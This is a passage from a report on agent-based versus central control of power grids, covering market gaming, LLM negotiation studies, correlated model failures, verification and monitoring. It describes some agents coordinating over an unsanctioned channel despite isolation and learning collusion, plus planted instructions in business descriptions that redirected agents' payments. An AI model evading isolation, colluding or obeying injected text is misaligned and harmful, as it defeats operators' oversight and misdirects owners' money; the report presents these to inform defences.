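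Enron's traders exploited a related weakness in California in 2000. According to a memo the company's lawyers wrote that December, traders overstated demand in one part of the state and understated it in another, which tended to raise the congestion charge on the path between them. They then corrected the schedule and collected payments for the capacity they had freed. Software can find such tricks without studying the rules. *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (2025) cites simulations in which agents learned increase-decrease gaming in training, without information about the network or other participants' costs.

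The same paper lists safeguards, including price caps, long-term contracts, some randomness in the process, and checks of announced plans against past behaviour. Caps reduce the profit but do not remove the incentive. Comparing plans with past behaviour penalises a household that has just bought a second car, and a patient agent can inflate its record by consuming more on ordinary days.

A separate price at each connection point removes the mismatch that the gas plant exploited, because power behind the full line would sell for very little. But local prices make the market more complicated, and generators on the side of the line that is short of power can still overcharge. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulated market used local prices of this kind.

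### Bargaining between unequal agents

When two agents bargain directly, no market sets the price. Suppose a hospital on a small grid would lose 100 without the energy in a neighbour's battery, and the battery's owner could sell that energy elsewhere for 20. Any price between 20 and 100 leaves both better off. If the battery's agent can convince the hospital's agent that it will never accept less than 90, the hospital does best to pay 90. Both agents therefore have a strong reason to commit early. But if the hospital's agent has meanwhile bound itself to pay no more than 30, there is no deal, the hospital loses its supply, and the two sides together forgo a gain of 80.

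Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested language models in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew the demand for the product. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average where ideal bargainers would need 1.25. When the rules penalised delay, it used up 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gains. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the best.

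More capable agents didn't always get the larger share of the gains. In Anthropic's Project Deal, which Liang and Xu discuss, employees' agents traded real belongings, and the more capable models sold for more and bought for less. Liang and Xu found the same tendency between models from one company, but not across companies. Alibaba's best model kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to competitors' best models. The patience assigned to each agent in its instructions, and disclosed to both sides, mattered most, accounting for 90 per cent of the explainable variation in shares. An owner can therefore profit by assigning an agent more patience than the owner has, which is again misreporting.

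Two other experiments suggest where the models negotiate poorly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents could usually state what the other side wanted but rarely used this knowledge to trade concessions, and opening offers strongly influenced the result. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models and found that friendly signals led them to concede too much, while pressure made their behaviour brittle.

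Agents that buy on a customer's behalf can give more weight to the speed of an offer than to its price. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market where customers' agents ordered meals or hired contractors from agents that represented businesses. The first proposal to arrive won 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and the third rarely won. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may compare offers more carefully, but a buyer of such agents should check whether they do.

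On a grid, this bias towards the first offer would favour the battery with the fastest connection over the cheapest one. The contract net is vulnerable because Smith's version lets a manager award a task before bidding closes. An ordinary program can collect the offers until the deadline and rank them by price without showing the model which came first, but this delays every contract. A second program can reject any deal that would lose its owner money, provided someone keeps the owner's cost figures up to date. For emergencies, the owners can agree on a tariff beforehand so that the battery's agent gains nothing by threatening to refuse, though the tariff will sometimes be too low to cover the battery owner's costs.

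### Messages as a way in

For a negotiating agent that follows fixed rules, the main danger in the messages it receives is a false number. A language model is more exposed because it receives both instructions and data as text, and it may treat a sentence in an offer as an order. When businesses in Magentic Marketplace planted false instructions in their own descriptions, some models sent all their payments to the manipulator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the tricks tested. The choice of model makes a large difference, but operators should not rely on it alone.

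One compromised agent can do damage well beyond its own device. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that each do part of a task and decide which agent gets the rest. A single malicious agent could make every task fail. Other attacks multiplied the text the models had to process by up to 7.7, or extracted up to 94 per cent of the relevant past tasks that honest agents had stored.

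As a defence, Laws and colleagues used cryptography to record every action so that no agent could later deny what it had done. An auditing program, partly a language model, then identified 98 per cent of the attacks and the agents responsible, while adding almost no delay to the agents' work. The tests used reasoning puzzles rather than machinery, and the attackers didn't work together. The audit also happens after the agents have acted, so it could help exclude an agent from the next auction but couldn't stop a breaker from opening.

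A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but not that the message is true, since a compromised agent can sign a false one. Signing also requires someone to issue, replace and withdraw keys for every device for as long as the equipment lasts.

A fixed message vocabulary blocks more forms of manipulation. If an offer can contain only a quantity, a price and a time, as in PowerMatcher, it can't contain an instruction, and a simple program can discard values outside the possible range. But an agent then can't report a situation that the designers didn't foresee. The restriction also affects buyers and sellers differently. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent in negotiations between copies of GPT-5-mini, while some of Google's models shifted in favour of sellers.

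Operators can also limit which agents can communicate with each other. A charger needs to reach its feeder's auctioneer but not a charger across town. Such limits contain a compromised agent, but they also prevent some useful cooperation, such as finding backup supplies on a neighbouring feeder. Operators need to monitor the limits because agents may get around them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated over an unsanctioned channel in July 2026. Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages. Those that Salazar-Peña and colleagues simulated learned to cooperate just by watching shared indicators, which was useful there but would help a cartel equally well.

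### What changes under a single controller

Misreporting comes more from having separate owners than from having separate programs. A utility that owns a thousand local agents can give them all the same objective, so that none has a reason to misreport to the others. A central controller that serves many owners still relies on them to report their needs, which they could misreport.

| Risk | One controller, one owner | One controller, many owners |
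|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | Disappears, apart from faulty sensors | Remains, because owners can misstate their needs and costs to the controller |
| Collusion | Becomes open monopoly if the owner sets the price | Remains possible in what the owners report |
| Congestion gaming | Disappears inside the company, which can still game payments from a neighbouring grid | Remains if owners receive payments for relief |
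| Bargaining | Disappears from daily operation | Moves to the contracts that set the controller's rules |
| Manipulated messages | Fewer messages between agents, but a false reading or a stolen password can affect the whole network | The same, with outsiders supplying much of the data |

In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the colluding algorithms earned less profit than a single owner would have. A private company that controls every generator in a region doesn't need to collude, so customers depend on a regulator to limit its prices. If the company that runs the controller also owns some of the batteries, it can favour them in ways that look like ordinary technical decisions. The usual remedy is an independent operator that owns no generation, but it then has to guard against false bids from the generators' owners.

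## Making the agents different enough not to fail together

Honest agents can still fail together if they share a flaw. A utility that runs the same program at 1,000 substations has 1,000 separate computers, so a burnt-out circuit board disables only one. But an input that crashes the program will crash it at every substation that receives that input, and a storm or a change in the grid's frequency can produce the same input at all of them.

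When several components fail at once from one shared fault or condition, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The design diversity that advocates of local agents count on helps, but usually much less than a simple calculation suggests, because different designs tend to fail on the same occasions.

### How a small shared cause changes the odds

Suppose a substation has two controllers, and either can do the job alone. Each fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times (0.001 × 0.001).

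Now suppose that 5 per cent of each controller's failures come from a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both is then

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.0000509

or 5.09 in 100,000, about 51 times the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third controller with the same weakness would only reduce it to 5.00 in 100,000, while cutting the shared portion of failures from 5 to 1 per cent would reduce it to 1.10.

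It is hard to determine what portion of their faults the agents share. Two copies of one program that receive the same input share all their software faults.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming is an old method for reducing shared faults. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority's answer. Early estimates of the method's reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently.

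In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

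Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99 per cent of the tests. According to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together.

Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

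### Why hard inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programmers who never meet can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ* be the share of all the programs that competent teams might write that fail on a given input. A program picked at random fails with a probability equal to the average of *θ* over all inputs. Two such programs both fail on a given input with probability *θ*², so over all inputs

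chance that both fail = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The squared average is the figure for independent failures. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, a tenth of programs fail on each hard input, and none fail on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 demands on average, like the controllers above. But two programs fail together once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent. On a grid, the hard inputs might include a sensor that freezes at a plausible value or the hour that occurs twice when the clocks go back.

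Building the agents with different methods therefore helps more than having different people write them. Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs produced in different ways. Their version replaces the variance with a covariance, which is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. An optimiser and a short table of fixed limits are more likely to have a negative covariance than two optimisers.

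*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If all the versions go through the same tests, the faults that remain are the ones those tests can't find.

### The dispute, and what diversity still gained

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, attacked the experiment, as did several of his former students. They said that its student programmers had worked too casually on too small a problem with too little testing, and that UCLA's own experiments had given different results.

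Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that UCLA had published no test of independence. UCLA had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA team that included one of the critics ran the test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. The objection about size has more force, because the programs were only a few hundred lines long and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other applications.

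Diversity still reduced failures in the same experiment. A single version failed in 70 of every 100,000 tests on average, while a majority vote of three versions failed in 4, a reduction by a factor of about 17. In NASA's experiment, voting reduced failures by a factor of 30. But if the failures in the original experiment had been independent, three versions would have failed only about once in a million tests. A supplier who multiplies the versions' separate failure rates together is therefore claiming a reliability that nobody has demonstrated.

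Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't confirm such a promise at the highest levels of reliability. The usual target for critical aircraft systems is one failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

### The same software in 114 telephone switches

In 1990, AT&T's long-distance network had 114 large switches that routed calls and exchanged messages about which were working. On the afternoon of 15 January, a switch in New York had a minor hardware problem and stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered. AT&T (1990) described this as a normal routine in a technical account for its customers.

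When the switch started working again, its neighbours began updating their records to show this. If a second message from New York arrived during the update, a flaw in the program made the neighbour reset itself. It then recovered and triggered the same fault in its own neighbours. *All Circuits are Busy Now* traces the flaw to one misplaced instruction and reports that the network blocked more than 50 million calls in the nine hours before it stabilised. Engineers ended the chain reaction by reducing the number of messages between switches, according to Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990*.

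Control was distributed and no central computer had failed, but AT&T had loaded the new software into all 114 switches in mid-December. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) quotes a trade magazine in which one of the company's directors explained this. The software ran for a month before the flaw brought the network down, because the flaw mattered only when two messages arrived close together. A week's trial on ten switches would probably have missed it. But if half the switches had kept the old program, the chain of resets would have stopped at each of them.

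### One setting in Germany's solar inverters

Products from different makers can share a weakness if they all follow the same rule. German connection rules from 2005 and 2006 required small generators on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz, a sign of surplus power. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, notes that solar power was negligible at the time.

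Solar power then grew quickly. The German economy ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services* compares the capacity at risk with 9 to 13 large power stations. The reserve for the whole European grid could make up for a loss of only 3 gigawatts. The frequency is practically the same everywhere, so the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid, all working as designed, would have switched off almost simultaneously. This would have turned a small surplus into a huge shortage.

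The government ordered a retrofit in July 2012 and allowed three years for it. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) had estimated the cost for solar systems at €65 million to €175 million, excluding the cost of managing the work. pv magazine (2014) reported a programme covering 200,000 installations. The programme ran late because grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. Systems of 10 kilowatts or less were exempt.

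The retrofit gave older systems different switch-off frequencies, according to pv Europe, and newer inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. Neither remedy required the systems to run different software. Varying the thresholds would have cost very little if the original rules had specified it.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Companies that sell language-model agents often build them on another company's model, so two competing products may use the same model. Even models from different developers learn from much of the same text.

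*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve.

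Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models would share more errors than random choice predicts even if they erred independently. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by checking how other models went wrong on the same question. On average, their 38 models still shared more errors than chance would produce.

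Shared errors greatly reduce the value of extra opinions. If the errors of *n* agents correlate at *ρ*, averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between small models that estimated rough quantities, so 30 answers were worth 1.65 independent ones. For GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average of 0.77. By the same formula, all three together are worth about 1.2.

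A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote didn't always select the right answer.

The average correlation between pairs of models also understates the risk that every model fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 3.3 per cent of the questions, about 30 times the 0.11 per cent that a standard statistical model predicted from their average correlation. The gap remained when the pool had only one model from each provider. An operator using several agents as backups for one another should therefore check how often they all fail together, not only their average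 correlation.

When agents write control software, the programs they produce can also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. Among 48 versions, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Many of the programs used the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by agents from several vendors. Taking the majority answer from three versions still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. More than half of the versions never failed, so much of the gain came from outvoting a few bad ones.

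*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested code from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five versions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five versions came from one model, the share was 24 per cent. Changing the prompt made little difference. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, which is when a backup is most useful.

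The evidence conflicts on whether better models fail in more similar ways. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models in its test, and an average of 0.90 among the eight others. The studies used different tasks and measures, and none tested models operating infrastructure. A buyer can't infer diversity from a vendor's name or a model's quality, and has to measure it on the task the agents will perform.

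### Shared information

Different models still fail together if they all rely on the same false report. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) let language models trade in a simulated market, with copies of one model in each run. With accurate information, the agents kept the price close to the true value. When they all received commentary claiming that the displayed value was too high, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Batteries from ten makers would run a similar risk if they all bid on the same faulty wind forecast. This would add to the synchronised bidding that even a correct price can cause.

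*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) adds shared memory, tools and messages to the list and concludes that mixing vendors helps less than it appears to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents tend to move towards an apparent consensus even when it is wrong, so discussion can make them more likely to fail together. If agents are supposed to check one another, each should record its answer before it sees the others'.

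### Finding and reducing what the agents share

An operator can begin by listing everything that more than one agent depends on.

| Shared item | How it can disable many agents | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Program or model | One input triggers the same error everywhere | Back it up with a different method, such as fixed limits |
| Training data or simulator | All the agents learn the same wrong response | Train some agents on other data, and test all of them on real records |
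| Supplier | A bankruptcy or break-in affects every customer | Keep a second supplier, or make sure the agents can run without the first |
| Clock | A wrong time signal makes agents act in the wrong market interval | Add a second time source and a check for sudden jumps |
| Settings | All the agents act at the same threshold | Spread the thresholds |
| Update channel | One bad update reaches every site | Update in groups, with separate approval for each |
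| Forecasts and prices | All the agents act on the same false figure | Compare it with local measurements and a second source |

Varying everything would be too expensive, so the operator has to rank the items on the list by how much load or generation each could remove at once. The German case suggests that no shared item should be able to disconnect more power than the reserve can replace. A region with a 500-megawatt reserve and 2,000 megawatts of batteries would need at least four groups of batteries that don't share a program, a threshold or an update date.

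Updates should go to one group at a time, with a wait between groups long enough to include a busy period. The last group can stay on the old version for months, so that a fault like AT&T's in the new version would not affect every group. Urgent security patches are the exception, because each week of delay leaves the remaining groups open to a known attack.

To test for coincident errors, the operator gives all the candidate agents the same inputs and compares their failures. If one agent fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and another fails *F*₂, independent failures would overlap in about *F*₁ × *F*₂ ÷ *T* tests. For example, if two agents fail 50 and 40 of 10,000 tests, the expected overlap is 0.2, so 12 joint failures would mean that the agents share a serious weakness. A third agent that fails 80 tests, but none that the first fails, may be a better partner for the first. The tests should include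 many extreme and faulty inputs, since few failures occur under ordinary conditions.

Tieman and Markou offer a less demanding screening method that needs no access to a model's internals. They collect answers to ordinary open-ended questions and measure how much less space two models' answers take up when compressed together rather than separately. The least similar pairs still shared more errors than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a group of agents more reliable.

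### What diversity costs

Each additional design needs its own patches, spare parts and trained staff, and is used less, so there are fewer chances to find its faults. The designs also have to work together. Three products, each with two versions in service, make six variants and 15 pairings to test. A strict message standard reduces this work, but the standard is then something all the designs share, as the 50.2-hertz rule was.

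Diversity also gives attackers more ways in. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance each year of breaking into any given product. A utility that uses one product everywhere has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of all its agents. With three equally common products and independent flaws, the chance of losing all of them falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance of losing at least a third rises to 27 per cent. Diversity is therefore worthwhile if the network can survive an attacker controlling a third of its agents, but otherwise it nearly triples the utility's risk.

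### Diverse backups for a central controller

A central controller can also combine different designs, and engineers have built such systems for decades. Knight and Leveson describe how two different programs on separate processors control the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects and the crew can land without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs produced different results.

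Running two programs and stopping the system when they disagree catches more errors but causes more unnecessary stops. With the failure rates from the start of this section, a single program gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 demands. Two programs both fail only about once in 20,000 demands, but one fails alone, and the disagreement stops the system, about 19 times in 10,000. This suits a railway, where trains can safely stop at a red signal. A power grid has no equivalent safe stop, but it can run for a few minutes without new central orders because governors and relays keep working locally. In that time, a second, simpler program can take over and keep the lines within fixed limits. It should have its own measurements, or a false reading will affect both programs.

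A central controller with two dissimilar programs can therefore be more diverse than 1,000 identical local agents. Diversity may also be cheaper at the centre, because the utility installs the second program only once. To vary its local agents, it has to install and maintain a different product in hundreds of substations.

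## Making decisions open to inspection

A utility that buys three different products to avoid shared flaws gives its engineers three designs to understand, so design diversity makes inspection harder. Advocates of local agents hope that the small size of each program makes up for this. That depends on whether an inspector wants to predict what an agent will do or explain afterwards why it did it. Either task can be hard for the whole system even when both are easy for every agent in it.

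### A readable agent in an unpredictable system

Take the thermostat agent from the Olympic Peninsula trial. With the prices and comfort settings used to illustrate it earlier, its formula reduces to

bid = 75 + 12.5 × (room temperature − 22)

An engineer can predict what the agent will bid at any temperature, for example $100 at 24°C. A record of the temperature, the bid and the clearing price fully explains what the agent did.

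Now suppose that 1,000 homes with this agent, each with a 3-kilowatt air conditioner, share a feeder with spare capacity, so the wholesale price sets the clearing price. The clearing price then falls from $101 to $99. If the room temperatures are spread evenly from 22 to 26°C, the number of air conditioners running rises from 480 to 520, adding 120 kilowatts of load. If every room is at 24°C, the number rises from zero to 1,000, adding 3,000 kilowatts.

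The software is the same in both cases. The difference comes from the mix of temperatures, which depends on the weather and on prices over the past few hours. No agent's code contains this mix, so an inspector needs readings from many homes, or a good simulation of them, to predict the jump.

With a central controller, individual decisions are harder to explain than the overall result. An engineer can feed it yesterday's data and see what it would order for the whole feeder, but explaining why it switched off one home may mean tracing how it weighed that home against 999 others.

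### Rules that are too long to read

Readable rules are the simplest aid to inspection, but they have to be short. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, belongs to the family of systems that engineers are developing to succeed TCAS. Its original design was a lookup table. Anyone can understand a single entry, which gives the best turn for a given distance, angle and speed. But the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), so nobody can read all of it.

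Researchers built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, which need less than 3 megabytes. People can't read these networks, so the researchers used formal verification. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs someone tries, formal verification proves mathematically that a program's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range.

### What the ACAS Xu proofs covered

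Each network receives five numbers: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and both speeds. It scores five possible advisories, which are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. A separate network covers each combination of the previous advisory (one of five) and the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation (one of nine values).

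The Reluplex algorithm checks whether any input makes a neural network violate a given condition. It works on networks in which each neuron either passes on a positive input (on) or outputs zero (off). Once a verifier has fixed which neurons are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check, but a network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex eliminates most of them by fixing a neuron's state only when it has to. If it shows that no input violates the condition, the condition holds.

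| Condition | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Held for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Held for all |
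| Six conditions about particular situations | 1 for each condition | Four held, one failed, one had no answer in time |

The first row alone took more than four days of computing. The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. The condition being checked was wrong, and a verifier can't detect that. The single failure in the last row was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

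Verification has become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks within a limit of about two minutes each. They proved 139 and found violations in 47.

But none of these conditions rules out a collision, because each concerns a single advisory, while a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the advisories and the aircraft's movements together. They started from near collisions and worked backwards one second at a time, rounding positions, speeds and headings so that a computer could check every case. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that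 flies straight.

Even so, they found near collisions, usually within a minute of computing, and confirmed them on the original networks without the rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. They did prove that a version with rounded data is safe when the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but it is unsafe at 950 to 1,000 feet per second. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), whose method covers encounters of unlimited length, found an unsafe advisory in a related network for vertical manoeuvres. The network advised the aircraft to climb, then switched to an advisory for a fast descent.

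A proof about one charging agent would leave the same gap, because it could show that the agent always bids correctly without showing anything about the load on the feeder.

### Larger networks

Most leading verifiers calculate the range of values that each neuron can produce and pass these ranges through the network. The ranges tend to be too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example: if *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1, then (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + (*x*₁ − *x*₂) equals 2*x*₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but a method that treats the two brackets as unrelated gets −4 to 4. If a range is too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases. Memory and the number of cases, which can grow exponentially, limit verification in practice.

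The most relevant test for grid operators in the 2026 competition used neural networks that estimate how power stations should run to meet demand at the lowest cost. The networks had up to 680,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The verifiers had to check whether the estimates stay close enough to the limits on lines, generators and voltages when demand varies slightly around a known pattern. The winning tool settled 68 of the 69 cases, proving 62 and finding violations in six.

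The same tool proved all 18 statements about an image network with 138 million parameters, but each concerned changes to the pixels of one picture. It proved only 123 of 200 statements about two tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, with at most 76,000 parameters. Another tool reported proofs of all 200, but this test contains few false statements that would reveal whether a tool reports invalid proofs. Verifiers also have bugs, and in the main part of the competition the fourth-placed tool gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, while the winner gave one. A buyer should ask for important proofs to be repeated with a second tool.

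A language model that accepts free text has too many possible inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts that are ten pieces long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that proofs about all inputs are practical only if the inputs follow a structure that a verifier can describe compactly, such as a fixed grammar. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of individual attention layers in GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, for inputs close to a given example. This is much weaker than a proof of which breaker an agent will open. An operator who needs guarantees should put a small ordinary program between the language model and the equipment, and verify that program.

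### Logs, monitors and contracts

An inspector can use a log to explain a decision that nobody could have predicted. The log should contain the readings and messages that the agent received, its settings and program version, and what it did. Storage is not an obstacle, since a thousand agents that bid every five minutes send 288,000 bids a day, or less than 60 megabytes at 200 bytes each. However, open bids reveal when people are at home and make collusion easier, so an inspector can have immediate access while the public gets only delayed or aggregated data. The inspector should also compare the log with a meter that the agents don't control, because an agent with a faulty sensor will record the wrong number.

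A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks each of an agent's actions against fixed limits and blocks any that would exceed them. It lets engineers guarantee that the agent's actions stay within those limits, even if they can neither read nor verify the agent itself. The monitor has to allow for delays in the equipment. If a pump takes two minutes to stop, the monitor must start shutting it down while the tank still has room for two more minutes of flow. A larger safety margin makes the guarantee stronger, but it also means blocking more actions that would have been harmless.

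Contracts extend such guarantees to groups of agents. Each contract states what an agent assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees. On the feeder with 40 kilowatts to spare, each charger's agent could assume that it will receive a new limit every five minutes. It would guarantee to draw no more than the latest limit, and to stop if none arrives. The feeder's agent would assume that the chargers keep these guarantees, and would guarantee that their limits never total more than 40 kilowatts.

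Together, these contracts keep the total within 40 kilowatts, regardless of how the programs work inside. Before the feeder's agent raises one charger's limit, it has to lower another's and wait for confirmation, or the total could briefly exceed 40 kilowatts. The contracts prevent only what someone thought to forbid, so all the chargers could still start in the same second unless someone adds a limit on how fast the total may rise.

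Writing contracts takes skill, and language models can do only part of the work so far. In *ConVer* (2026), models wrote contracts for ordinary software and a verifier checked the result. The best model succeeded on 7 of 11 programs from a standard collection. On 24 harder programs, contracts raised the success rate from 42 to 62 per cent. More capable models did better, and the test didn't include the strongest ones.

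### Drexler's open agency model

In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes making AI decisions easier to inspect by dividing planning and action among separate systems. Advanced AI is usually pictured as a single agent that forms plans and carries them out, and its goals and plans may stay hidden inside it. Under Drexler's proposal, several models suggest plans for a stated goal, and independent ones compare and criticise them. Other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with fixed budgets and deadlines, while independent monitors check the results and guide changes to the plan. Because one system has to act on another's plan, the plan must exist in a readable form, and the evaluators can reject one that is poorly explained.

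Drexler accepts that a single agent may be better for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving. On a grid, his approach would suit scheduling maintenance or preparing a restart plan, but not the work of relays. The agents also don't have to be simple, since a very capable model could fill any of the roles.

A serious remaining objection is that a group of agents may behave like one large agent that nobody has examined, even if inspectors have approved every member. Richard Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* points out that cooperating agents can achieve more than any one of them, and that competition within a group could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. One of Drexler's readers adds that even an organisation of honest agents is under pressure to obtain a larger budget. In a small example from electricity markets, some generators in Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulations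 learned to keep prices high by punishing competitors. An inspector couldn't have found this by looking at one generator's bids.

Another reader replies that operators will use the log to identify deceptive agents and stop using them. This reader would also have 10 to 20 other agents check each plan, which would take 10 to 20 times as much computing power. The extra checks help only if the checkers make different mistakes, and language models make many of the same ones.

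Ngo's essay suggests two other reasons for optimism. A group whose members have different goals may be less single-minded than one agent of equal ability. The members also have to communicate in a shared language, which people may be able to read. Limiting how much they can send might make their messages clearer, but a commenter warns that well-compressed messages look like noise. A fixed message vocabulary avoids this.

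The objection also applies to a single large agent, whose internal parts exchange no readable messages. Separate roles at least give inspectors somewhere to look. But approving agents individually isn't enough, and someone also has to examine the group as if it were one agent.

### One log, one clock, one view

Decisions are easier to inspect with a central controller, because it records events in a single log using one clock. Separate agents each keep their own log and use their own clock. If two clocks differ by two seconds, the records may not show whether a breaker opened before or after the neighbouring line overloaded.

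The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 is the best-known case of control rooms that each had only part of the information about the grid. A joint American and Canadian task force investigated it and published its final report in 2004. At 14:14 that day, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without any warning on the screens. The operators relied on alarms to notice changes, so they took the silence to mean nothing was wrong. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had disconnected and reconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm about it. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the company's major lines sagged into trees and disconnected.

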